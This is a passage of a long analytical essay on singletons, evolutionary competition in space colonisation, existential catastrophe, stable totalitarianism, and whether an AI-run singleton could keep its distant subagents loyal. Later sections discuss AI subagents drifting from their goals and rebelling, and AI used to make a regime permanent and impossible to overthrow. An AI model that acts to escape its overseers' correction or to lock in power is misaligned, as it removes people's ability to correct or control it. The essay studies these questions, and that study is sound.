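A tax could stop this. If the faster group paid 0.99% of its wealth each year to the slower one, both would grow at 2.01% and their shares would stay at 99% and 1%. More generally, Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This would sacrifice less useful work than a ban, because outsourcing would continue wherever it was most useful. Agents without inner lives could still do valuable work, as long as they did not take over the space that eudaemonic agents need.

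A single country could not solve the problem this way. Suppose two equally rich countries start with the same 99-to-1 mix, and only one imposes the tax. In the untaxed country the fast growers take over, and growth approaches 3%. After 1,000 years the taxed country has about half a percent of the two countries' combined wealth. The tax has stopped selection between the agents inside that country, but not between the two countries. Governments that foresaw this might abandon the tax long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no external competitors to overtake it if it were less productive. He thinks it could keep this advantage even as it spread through space, by building obedience into its colonists.

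The example is exaggerated in one respect. Wealth that grew at 3% for 1,000 years would multiply about ten trillion times, and even an empire expanding at the speed of light could not gain territory exponentially for long. Without overall growth, a gap of one percentage point between growth rates means the slower group has to lose some of what it owns. If it could defend its property, its share would stop falling once there was nothing left to claim.

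### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who value a conscious, playful ("eudaemonic") way of life might not be able to preserve it just by paying for it. More productive agents might seize other people's property or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Values could also drift if a few eudaemonic agents in each generation changed their priorities and fewer converts replaced them. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people might all want it to exist in the distant future, but each would leave the expense to others because one contribution makes almost no difference.

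Preventing dangerous types of agent from arising would be very difficult. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random copying mistakes, but not the unpredictable effects of learning, growth and new combinations of abilities. A society that tried to prevent those effects might have to forbid all experimentation. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

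Eudaemonic agents might even survive a war for resources. They could form alliances with other types of agents, and if the allies could bind themselves permanently, the eudaemonic members of the winning side would be safe. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, created through a war that might have killed everyone. Bostrom would prefer to create a singleton without such a war. He adds that creating one could raise other risks, including an oppressive regime that is global and permanent.

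### Could patient agents compete just as well?

Both arguments assume that agents who care about something besides competing will compete less well. But such agents could put all their effort into competing now and pursue their other goals once they are secure. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, attributes this reply to Carl Shulman.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

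The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry one extra instruction. A probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of engineering knowledge, so the instruction might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Variation in the distances between stars would matter far more. In an infinite universe even this delay would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space limits how many galaxies either side can reach. Digital error correction would prevent copying errors from corrupting the instruction on the way.

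If Shulman is right, the case for a singleton is much weaker. An even split without waste would leave the Eudaimonians with half of the accessible universe, whereas the pessimistic version of the race would leave them with almost nothing. A monopoly would therefore be only twice as good for them as the even split.

Hanson agreed that this could work, but thought it would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. The hardscrapple chapter describes a similar possibility, in which frontier colonies sometimes leave behind a few settlers who prefer to stay put. The regions behind the frontier could then be "lively and full", and selection would oppose this only weakly. Hanson also expects that even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders, because sending an invasion force between stars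 would take more resources than the conquest would gain.

Physics gives some further support. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to work. Probes that cross the gaps between galaxies in single flights would go through far fewer generations. He also calculates that a fast expansion would need very little energy compared with the resources it would reach. Huge waste makes sense mainly when rivals have reached the same speed limit and launch ever more probes to improve their chances of winning the race.

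However, Sandberg's calculations also suggest that an even split is unlikely. In an open race, the side with more resources can send identical probes to the same targets at higher speed and take everything. The weaker side could sometimes win with a better strategy. In one example, the stronger side starts with 80% of a solar system's resources, launches immediately at 83% of the speed of light, and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The weaker side would need about 360 years by the same direct route, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes. The stronger side could do the same, however, so patient agents need a good share of the initial resources as well as a good plan.

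Shulman's reply is also stronger for space colonization than for the outsourcing scenario. Colonists lose little by postponing happiness, and they can stop competing once there is nothing left to claim. An upload may be less efficient for as long as it stays conscious. It could hand its affairs to unconscious software with instructions to wake it when the competition ended. But competition in an economy might never end, and if the instructions failed, no conscious being would be left to notice.

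### The case for competition

Hanson thinks that the colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in life at the frontier, which he compares to the lives of most wild animals and of most people in history, who lived near subsistence. He neither recommends nor condemns this future, since his opinion would depend on the realistic alternatives. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that selection will eventually leave descendants who simply value having more descendants. He has long been used to the idea that they will be strange, but accepts that others may find it disturbing.

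Hanson also credits competition with keeping cultures healthy. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak governments may be a big reason why there was so much competition, and therefore so much cultural evolution, in the past. Stronger governments could allow societies to function with much less competition, and their cultures might then adapt less well. He had hoped that stronger governance could correct harmful cultural drift, and he cannot think of a more promising remedy, but he suspects that most societies would use that governance for something else.

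Bostrom concedes part of this in his 2005 note. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may reach it. More successful neighbours also give reformers a model to copy. A badly run singleton would have none of these protections, although a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

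Much of the disagreement is about what the winners of a long competition would be like, which nobody knows. Assadi notes that selection for better digital workers might produce minds that enjoy their work more, or minds that are more afraid of performing badly. Both might work equally hard. If the winners enjoyed their work more, Hanson's frontier would be a fairly good place to live, and a singleton that abolished it would have less to offer.

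### When would competition decide the future?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad. His main historical example is the switch to farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and no one could choose for humanity as a whole.

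This kind of pressure can seem absent today because many countries keep practices that appear to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power. Assadi suspects that the present is unusual, because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the fittest institutions. If growth and invention eventually slowed, selection would have time to catch up.

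Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but harmful. Strong coordination between independent powers could do the same without a government. Failing both, a strong advantage for defence could let each society ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of these, its probability is at least

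P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put each of these at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be under about 22% to bring that chance below 1%. The calculation assumes that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

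A world government would make it possible to choose the future, but it might choose badly. It might also rule for a million years and then break up into competing states, with most of the Earth's habitable lifetime still to come.

Coordination without a government sometimes works very well. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They watched each other and needed no outside enforcer. Rival powers would find it much harder to check for cheating. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty, and to hide a way to cheat in it. The winner's program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

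Independent powers that coordinated strongly enough to control evolution everywhere might well count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. Defence is therefore the only one of Assadi's conditions that clearly leaves rivals independent. It has protected disadvantaged ways of life before, as when the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did not have to compete with farmers as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another.

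However, defence only protects what a society already holds. A society that stopped competing as soon as its own star was safe would lose the rest of the galaxy to others. To get more, it would have to follow Shulman's strategy of competing until everything had an owner, and Assadi is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for such distant benefits. A singleton could start using resources for what it valued much sooner, because it would have no rivals for the rest.

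## When would losing control be an existential catastrophe, and for whom?

A singleton without rivals can devote everything it owns to its goals, so it would lose a great deal if overthrown. It might regard any successful rebellion as an existential catastrophe, meaning a disaster that destroys the long-term future. Whether anyone else should agree depends on what the singleton was doing with its power and what replaces it.

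### Permanent loss

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specifies that the potential must be for desirable development, so a rich and powerful civilisation can be an existential catastrophe if it does almost nothing worthwhile.

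The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or what Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include an AI singleton. Ord's refers only to humanity, but he does not mean to exclude other animals, our successors or creatures elsewhere, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains.

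A singleton could cause several of the existential catastrophes Bostrom listed in 2013. If it blocked new technology forever, humanity would stagnate. If it developed advanced technology and wasted it, he would call the result a "flawed realization". The fall of a good singleton could be a "subsequent ruination", in which a civilisation reaches roughly the best technology possible, has good prospects and then loses them. If the singleton was bound from the start to break up, that too would be a flawed realization in Bostrom's terms. He suggests that humanity might never reunite after such a split.

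People living through a disaster may not know whether it is permanent. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe by what actually happens or by what one could expect at the time. Suppose a tyranny has a 90% chance of lasting forever, and humanity will have a great future if it falls. When the tyrant takes power, humanity loses 90% of the expected value of its future, so the takeover is already an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition. If the tyranny later falls, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe under the definition based on what actually happens.

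### Whose loss?

Bostrom (2013) points out that the size of a loss depends on the standard used to measure it. If the aim is to advise a particular agent, one could use that agent's own preferences. He uses an ethical standard because he wants to know which risks society should try to reduce.

A machine that wants to cover planets in solar panels would lose nearly everything it values if rebels switched it off. By its own standard, this would be as bad as extinction is by ours. But the panels were never ethically desirable, so the machine's loss of control would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

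The people a singleton governs might care most about what happens in their own lifetimes. Bostrom's 2002 paper considers the view that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. On this view, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation would be a major existential disaster if it took eighty years, because almost everyone alive today would miss it unless someone found a way to extend or preserve life. Bostrom leaves open whether this view is correct. A revolt that killed a whole generation and left a better world to the next would be a catastrophe on this view, but perhaps not on an impartial one.

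An impartial observer might also be much more patient. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because it would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources a civilisation could eventually use. If a singleton collapsed into ten thousand years of war and something equally good then replaced it, the war would be terrible for everyone who lived through it but would take away very little of the whole future.

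A late fall may also do less harm than an early one. Bostrom does not count the heat death of the universe as an existential catastrophe if humanity has already realised a good part of its potential. By the same reasoning, a singleton that fell after using most of its resources well would have little left to lose. However, Bostrom also suggests that it might be best to save energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would be more efficient. A singleton that waited could still have nearly everything to lose after billions of years.

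### What replaces the singleton

A successful rebellion against a singleton is not always a disaster, as some invented scores illustrate. Suppose the best achievable future scores 100 from an impartial view, and a future with nothing of value scores 0. A good singleton might score 80 if it lasted, and a bad one might score 5.

| Singleton | Successor | From an impartial view | By the singleton's own standard |
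|---|---|---|---|
| Good (80) | Better (95) | An improvement | A loss only if it cares who rules |
| Good (80) | Worse (5) | An existential catastrophe | Loses nearly everything |
| Bad (5) | Better (60) | A rescue | Loses nearly everything, unless the successor shares its goals |
| Bad (5) | Worse (0) | A small further loss, if reform was impossible | Loses nearly everything, unless the successor shares its goals |

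If a bad singleton could still have reformed, replacing it with something worse might destroy a great deal of potential. The score of 5 would then be too low, because it leaves out the chance of a much better future. If reform was impossible, most of the potential was already lost before the revolt.

The scores also affect how confident rebels should be before they act. Under the bad singleton, where revolt leads to either 60 or 0, revolt has the higher expected value if the chance of the better outcome is above about 8%. Under the good singleton, where revolt leads to either 95 or 5, that chance would have to be above 83%. Rebels who mistake a good government for a bad one could therefore do enormous harm, even if they are right that something better is possible.

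Some futures may be much worse than extinction. If a failed revolt against the bad singleton could lead to a world of lasting torment, scored at −100, the rebels would need to be about 66% confident of success. If the existing regime were already that bad, even extinction would be an improvement. Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe can sometimes be beneficial, for instance because it prevents a worse one.

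A good singleton that cared only about the quality of the future would step aside for a better successor. But it would first have to recognise one, and rebels with terrible plans might also claim to be better.

### Losing one colony

Most rebellions in a large domain would be attempts by one part to leave, not to replace the government everywhere. If a singleton has ten billion settled star systems, all equally valuable, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of going rogue, then on average ten will. If a rogue system ruins only itself, the expected loss is ten systems out of ten billion, or a billionth of the whole.

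If a single rogue can ruin everything, the civilisation survives only if none of the ten billion systems goes rogue. The probability of this is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰), or about e⁻¹⁰, which is roughly 0.005%. Ruin is therefore about 99.995% likely. To reduce that to 1%, the singleton would have to cut each system's chance of going rogue about a thousandfold, to one in a trillion.

The result depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If the same AI ran every system and all the copies either stayed loyal or rebelled together, the chance of ruin would be only one in a billion. When harm stays local, the expected loss would be the same, but there would be a tiny chance of losing every system instead of a near-certain loss of a few.

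A billionth of the future could still be vast. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A billionth of that is 10²⁵ years, so cruelty in ten rogue systems could cause more suffering than all of human history. This would be a moral disaster but not an existential catastrophe, because almost all of humanity's potential would remain.

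How bad losing control is for the singleton depends on its goals. If it wants as many happy people or solar panels as possible, losing a billionth of its resources means getting about a billionth less of what it wants. If it only wants to keep one planet safe, it could lose most of the galaxy and still succeed, as long as the rebels left that planet alone. If it wants to prevent slavery everywhere, a single colony that reintroduced slavery would defeat its purpose. From an impartial view, there may be no loss if a breakaway colony uses its independence well.

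How much the singleton loses also depends on when a colony leaves. A colony that leaves when the singleton has only two systems takes half of what exists, and may end up with half of everything if both sides expand equally fast. Under Bostrom's definition, a flawed realization achieves only a small part of the possible value, so losing half would probably not qualify, but losing 99.9% to rebels who wasted it would, even if the old government still ruled the rest.

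### Dangers that could spread

Bostrom thinks a civilisation with advanced technology and a good start would probably be hard to ruin. A disaster on one planet could not destroy all of the civilisation's self-sustaining colonies, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help it plan. He considers hostile outsiders, such as aliens, the main danger. But colonies do not protect against a disaster that spreads between stars, and each colony is another place where such a disaster could start.

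A simple model from the debate on space settlement combines these effects. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle planets that destroyed only themselves. With one planet, the chance of total destruction is about 10% per century, and with two it is about 1%. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. Beyond six, each added planet adds more danger than safety, and with a million planets the chance is about 63%.

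The clearest example is vacuum decay, an expanding bubble that could destroy any agency it reaches. A civilisation could trigger it only if our vacuum is metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill, which a hard enough push would dislodge. No known natural process, including the largest supernovae, comes close to providing such a push, according to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025). Extremely advanced technology might provide one. The paper reports a survey of physicists on how likely our vacuum is to be metastable and, if it is, how likely it is that an arbitrarily advanced civilisation could make it decay.

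A rogue colony could use vacuum decay only if our vacuum is metastable and its decay can be triggered deliberately. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at around 90%, but the chance that anyone could deliberately trigger its decay at only about 25%. The 25% figure combines a 10% chance through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance through instabilities in quantum gravity. Even the resources of the whole solar system would very probably not be enough to trigger decay. The essay still concludes that a completely hands-off approach to space colonisation would be unwise.

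This uncertainty about physics changes the earlier calculation. If the laws of nature make it impossible to trigger vacuum decay, ten billion colonies are no more able to do it than one. If there is a 25% chance that the laws allow it, and vacuum decay is the only danger that could spread, the chance of ruin cannot exceed 25%. Ten billion colonies would bring the chance very close to 25%, while a handful would leave it far lower. Even in the worst case, the expansion of space would keep the bubble from reaching galaxies that are distant enough.

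The physics of self-replicating machines is much less doubtful. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom worries about bacterium-sized robots that could consume the Earth's biosphere, and thinks they would be easier to build than a defence against them. In space, a hostile probe could copy itself using local material and send the copies to attack other systems. A participant in the settlement debate was certain that such machines were possible and guessed a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. A critic replied that an advanced civilisation could watch for them and destroy them early. The original author later agreed that defence might be easy, unless the machines had time to multiply in uninhabited space.

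The same author listed more speculative dangers, such as "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The author put the chance that strange matter is a real danger at 20% and guessed that people had yet to discover at least half of the threats on this scale. In a later essay, the author put the probability that any such threat was real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". Little is known about whether the 99.995% figure applies.

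A colony that only wants to govern itself has no reason to trigger vacuum decay, which would kill its own people too. The danger would come from accidents, or from someone who wanted to destroy everything. According to the list, the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering. If so, a cruel singleton would make rebels more likely to trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

The author proposed preventing such disasters with a system of government that would travel with settlers or ahead of them, observe any activity that could lead to a galaxy-wide disaster, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. The author acknowledged that this sounds very authoritarian.

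### A singleton nobody can remove

A government with those powers could itself be the existential catastrophe. As Bostrom writes in his 2005 note, a singleton makes all of civilisation depend on one agency, and if that agency is bad, no rivals or neighbours exist to correct it.

A singleton could cause an existential catastrophe without being deliberately cruel. In 2002, Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that took over the world and used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts. It might permanently stop humanity from developing further while believing it was doing good. He also described a small group that chose the goals of the first superintelligence, and an uploaded person who became far more intelligent than everyone else and stopped others from uploading. In each case, the future could reflect one narrow set of preferences and lose most of what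 was possible.

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the political version of this danger in his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), he notes that past totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived less than thirteen years, and China became much less repressive after Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky, and argues that a totalitarian state needs loyal successors to last, but that potential successors lose faith after contact with freer countries. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer countries.

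In Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate from the chapter, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the risk of one emerging were constant, this would be about 0.5% per century. Caplan adds that he has never lost sleep over the possibility. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of totalitarian rule that lasts for many millennia, or forever, at below 1% over roughly the next century. The two estimates are quite close, although both are very rough.

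A regime that lasted a thousand years and then fell would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom considers even a million years brief. Caplan's 5% would therefore be an estimate of the chance that totalitarianism will destroy humanity's potential only if such a regime usually stayed in power forever or did other irreversible damage.

80,000 Hours describes how AI might make such a regime permanent. War, internal resistance and failed successions have brought down totalitarian states. A dictator with sufficiently advanced AI might defeat foreign rivals, use surveillance to find opponents early, and leave an AI in charge with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting codes could keep those goals from changing. But 80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried this would have only a 5% chance of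 success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

Caplan is particularly worried that exaggerated fears of other disasters will persuade people to create a world government. He asks those who want countries to unite against such threats to consider "the possibility that unification itself is the greater threat". This is a serious objection to building a singleton to prevent unlikely dangers, but it is weaker if the dangers are as likely as some estimates for space settlement suggest.

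### Losing the right to leave

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that even a democratic world government would take away an important protection, because people would have nowhere else to go if it became oppressive. He also compares moving with voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics. People who move to another country do change the government they live under, so they have a much stronger reason to find out which one is better.

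Somin acknowledges that a world government could abolish border controls, making it easier for residents to move between regions and choose between local laws. But many national governments restrict movement inside their own borders, and a world government might do the same. Residents also couldn't escape the laws that applied everywhere.

A democracy might also become a dictatorship. Somin imagines a world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says the chance of this happening within a century is 37%. The correct figure is about 63%, because 37% is the chance that democracy survives all 100 years (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The correction strengthens his argument, but it does not show that the dictatorship would be permanent, and Somin himself thinks the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of creating a world government is far less than 50%.

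In space, a breakaway colony could restore the option of leaving. If the singleton and the colony each have an independent 10% chance of becoming permanently terrible, the chance that both do is 1%. A colony with a thousandth of the resources would not save most of the future unless it could grow, but it could take in refugees. It could also endanger everyone else, because someone there might learn to trigger vacuum decay.

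### The same protection in good and bad hands

Suppose a singleton can make itself impossible to overthrow, and will eventually fall if it doesn't. With the scores used earlier, a good singleton is worth 80 if it lasts and a bad one is worth 5. If a fall leads to a future worth 40 on average, permanent protection gains 40 points when the singleton is good and loses 35 when it is bad, so it is worth having only if the chance that the singleton is good is above about 47%. If the average is 60, the chance has to be above 73%. If a fall always leads to a future worth 5, protection never makes things worse.

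A surveillance system that could find a colony preparing to destroy the galaxy could also find dissidents planning to restore elections. Similarly, if no general could turn an AI police force against a good government, reformers might be unable to turn it against a bad one. The founders might sincerely believe that their singleton was good and be wrong. Bostrom asks what would happen if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was deeply flawed.

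One suggestion from the settlement debate is to make the surveillance much narrower. Automated inspectors would look only for a few technologies that could destroy everything, immediately delete all other information, and alert others instead of using force themselves. This would leave room for ordinary political opposition and even peaceful secession. But someone would have to draw up the list of what the inspectors look for, and a government that could change the list could add its opponents.

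## Where would a rebellion come from, and how dangerous would it be?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. They argue that an institution run by AI could escape most of them.

### What has ended regimes before

Outsiders can conquer a society, as Spanish conquistadors and their native allies did when the Aztec empire was about a century old. They can also upset a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton has no foreign neighbours unless it meets aliens or loses a colony.

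The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. It is unclear how often a ruler's death makes this much difference. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they die but the deaths of the rest change a great deal. An AI would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

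New technology can favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any earlier invention would let a powerless faction overtake a dominant one that could make as many loyal AI systems as it wanted.

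Suppose a singleton wants to stay in power, to obey some human population, and to leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the singleton has to give up one of these goals. It might then lose power without a fight, because obedience was one of its own goals.

Internal rebellions succeed either because people the government depends on, such as its soldiers, turn against the government or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win even if those people stay loyal. AI systems that shared the government's goals could replace the soldiers, and a large enough military advantage over the rebels would make the second kind of rebellion hopeless.

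This makes the loyalty of the AI systems crucial. Finnveden and colleagues think there are solid arguments that an institution could preserve a record of its goals and defend a dominant position, but they are less sure that its AI systems would keep acting on those goals for millions of years. An AI singleton could therefore still face a threat from its own subagents even if old age and foreign armies no longer endangered it.

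### The principal-agent problem

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent, who acts on a principal's behalf, to pursue the principal's aims rather than the agent's own. It arises when their aims differ and the agent knows things that the principal cannot easily check. It gets worse if the principal is slow to respond.

The governor of a distant colony could report that half of the colony's output has to go on defence, whether that is true or the governor is building a private fleet. The capital would have only the governor's word, and the fleet might be ready by the time an inspector arrived. If the governor is a copy of the AI that runs the capital, it may have no reason to lie unless its goals have changed since it left, and the capital cannot see whether they have.

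In an online debate about whether an AI singleton would be stable, a sceptic argued that no AI could avoid a trade-off between controlling its subagents and making them effective. An AI that wanted to dominate the physical universe would need subagents in many places, each with its own subgoals, because nothing travels faster than light. Strict control would limit the subagents' design and actions, so they would probably be worse at their jobs. Subagents with more autonomy might act against the AI's wider goals. The sceptic compared this to an army, in which units that can make decisions in the field generally fight better than units that have to wait for orders.

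An opponent replied that ant colonies do not generally have the problem. Humans have it mainly because we evolved to be selfish, and an AI's subagents would not need to have evolved that way. Someone else objected that even in an animal's body, cancers and autoimmune diseases turn some cells against the rest. The opponent answered that engineers could do better than evolution, since they already copy the most vital software so reliably that they never expect to see an error. Evolution has not made copying this reliable in living things, partly because a species that never mutated could not adapt when its environment changed.

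The sceptic then used this point against the opponent, arguing that a subagent also has to cope with unexpected conditions, so it cannot simply stay as it was when it was copied. The opponent took this as a concession that a singleton could last if it gave up some adaptability and efficiency, and suggested that an AI might accept that loss to avoid a wasteful race through space. The sceptic thought the subagents would have to give up at least all of their adaptability. They would need to keep their instructions in permanent memory, periodically wipe everything else, and destroy themselves if the permanent memory failed. The opponent replied that failing to imagine a better design is only weak evidence that none exists.

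### Ants, cancers and armies

The comparison with ants supports the opponent only up to a point. Ants from different colonies commonly attack each other, and although some species form huge supercolonies, none has taken over the world. Some evidence also suggests that honeybee workers favour their closest relatives when they choose which larvae to raise as queens. The opponent said that the comparison was with a single colony, which is fair if the singleton's parts stay in close contact. An outpost that has governed itself for 10,000 years might be more like a daughter colony. But daughter colonies fight because each has its own genes to spread, while an AI's outposts could all share the same goal.

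But identical copies will not always want the same thing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that humans have partly self-regarding goals, so copies of one human mind could conflict because each would want its own happiness. If a dictator filled every governorship with perfect copies of himself, each copy might think he should be the dictator. Perfect copying prevents this rivalry only if the original cares about some state of the world and does not mind which copy brings it about.

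The cancer example shows what can happen when faulty copies multiply. Error correction is a good defense against that, but it cannot stop a program from changing as it learns. As Finnveden and colleagues note, human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experience can alter. If an AI's goals were mixed up with the rest of its thinking in the same way, a governor might become disloyal without a copying error. An AI whose goals were completely separate from what it learned would be much safer, but nobody knows whether a capable one would be built that way.

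The military comparison illustrates the problem of slow information. A field commander who has to wait for orders may lose a battle even if every officer is perfectly loyal. So a singleton should let its subagents choose their own methods, but it does not follow that it has to let them choose their own goals. Loyal subagents could still get in each other's way, for example if two of them claimed the same asteroid without knowing each other's plans. Unlike rivals, who would want to win, they would want to settle the matter as soon as they heard from each other.

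The sceptic seems right that control has a cost and that subagents have to learn. The argument that this leads to rebellion is weaker, because it relies on the assumption that an agent free to adapt its methods will eventually change its aims. Whether the singleton could notice and correct such a change depends largely on how far away the agent is.

### How far can a government reach?

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to The Space Review. It takes about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and a reply takes as long again. If a colony 1,000 light years away revolted, the capital would hear about it 1,000 years later. A fleet travelling at 90% of the speed of light would need another 1,100 years to get there, so the rebels would have 2,100 years to prepare.

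No human government has managed anything like this. *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires* says no empire has extended more than about 110 days' journey from its capital, which is 7% of the time light takes to reach the nearest star. The true record may be longer, since ships from Britain could take six months or more to reach Australia, but six months is still only 12% of light's travel time. The essay concludes that no government could plausibly control another star system unless something can travel faster than light.

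How much a communication delay matters depends on how much can happen while a message is on its way. People who lived for thousands of years in a slowly changing society might tolerate a delay of four years. Orders would also go out of date more slowly in a civilisation that had no more technology to discover.

Fast minds would have the opposite problem. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* calculates that for a mind running a million times faster than ours, an exchange with a spacecraft 10 light years away would feel like 20 million years. Even getting an answer from Mars would take 15 to 90 subjective years. If the 110-day limit applied to subjective time, such a mind could govern only out to about seven times the Moon's distance. An AI could slow itself down to match its distant subagents, but they might not slow down too.

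In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) considers what existing law and politics would mean for missions to other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but they keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they send there and must continuously supervise private missions. They may also inspect one another's installations on other worlds, but the treaty describes these inspections as visits, which may be infeasible between stars. A state could therefore have legal authority over a starship but no practical way to exercise it.

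States have also been reluctant to give new international bodies power over them. Several, including the United States, have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it created an authority to govern seabed mining. Haqq-Misra therefore expects the major spacefaring states to oppose any interstellar federation, but treats this as a working hypothesis that future politics could overturn. This reluctance is a reason to doubt that states would create a singleton by treaty, but we can infer little from it about a singleton that already existed.

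The physical limits would apply to any ruler. Haqq-Misra writes that communication delays may "inevitably require some degree of autonomy" on interstellar missions. Supply ships could reach a settlement on Mars about every 26 months, but a colony at another star would have to make its own air, food and spare parts from the start. The capital therefore could not threaten to cut off supplies, which is one of the easiest ways to control a colony.

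At the largest distances, the expansion of the universe makes control impossible. If a civilisation spreads at more than 26% of the speed of light on average, signals from most of the volume it eventually occupies will never reach its home galaxy, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). No one in the home galaxy would learn of a revolt there, but the rebels could never reach the home galaxy either.

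Forethought's essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* concludes that any system that relies on observing and punishing crimes across millions of light years is bound to fail. One reason is that every nearby galaxy would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. A singleton could solve this problem by ordering the nearest loyal colony to attack. If that colony were five light years from the rebels, its fleet could arrive within 11 years of the revolt. But the colony would need a fleet and permission to use it without asking the capital, and a governor planning a rebellion would want both.

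The essay also predicts that some settled systems will go badly wrong as their cultures drift, and it proposes putting an AI guardian in every system before anyone arrives. Without such a safeguard, a large enough singleton should expect some of its colonies to revolt, and the important question is then how much harm they can do.

### A war between galaxies

Forethought's essay on path-dependence explains that defenders have had the advantage before, as with castles and the trenches of the First World War, but new weapons always ended it. In a civilisation with nothing left to invent, the advantage could last. If star systems were then very easy to defend, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

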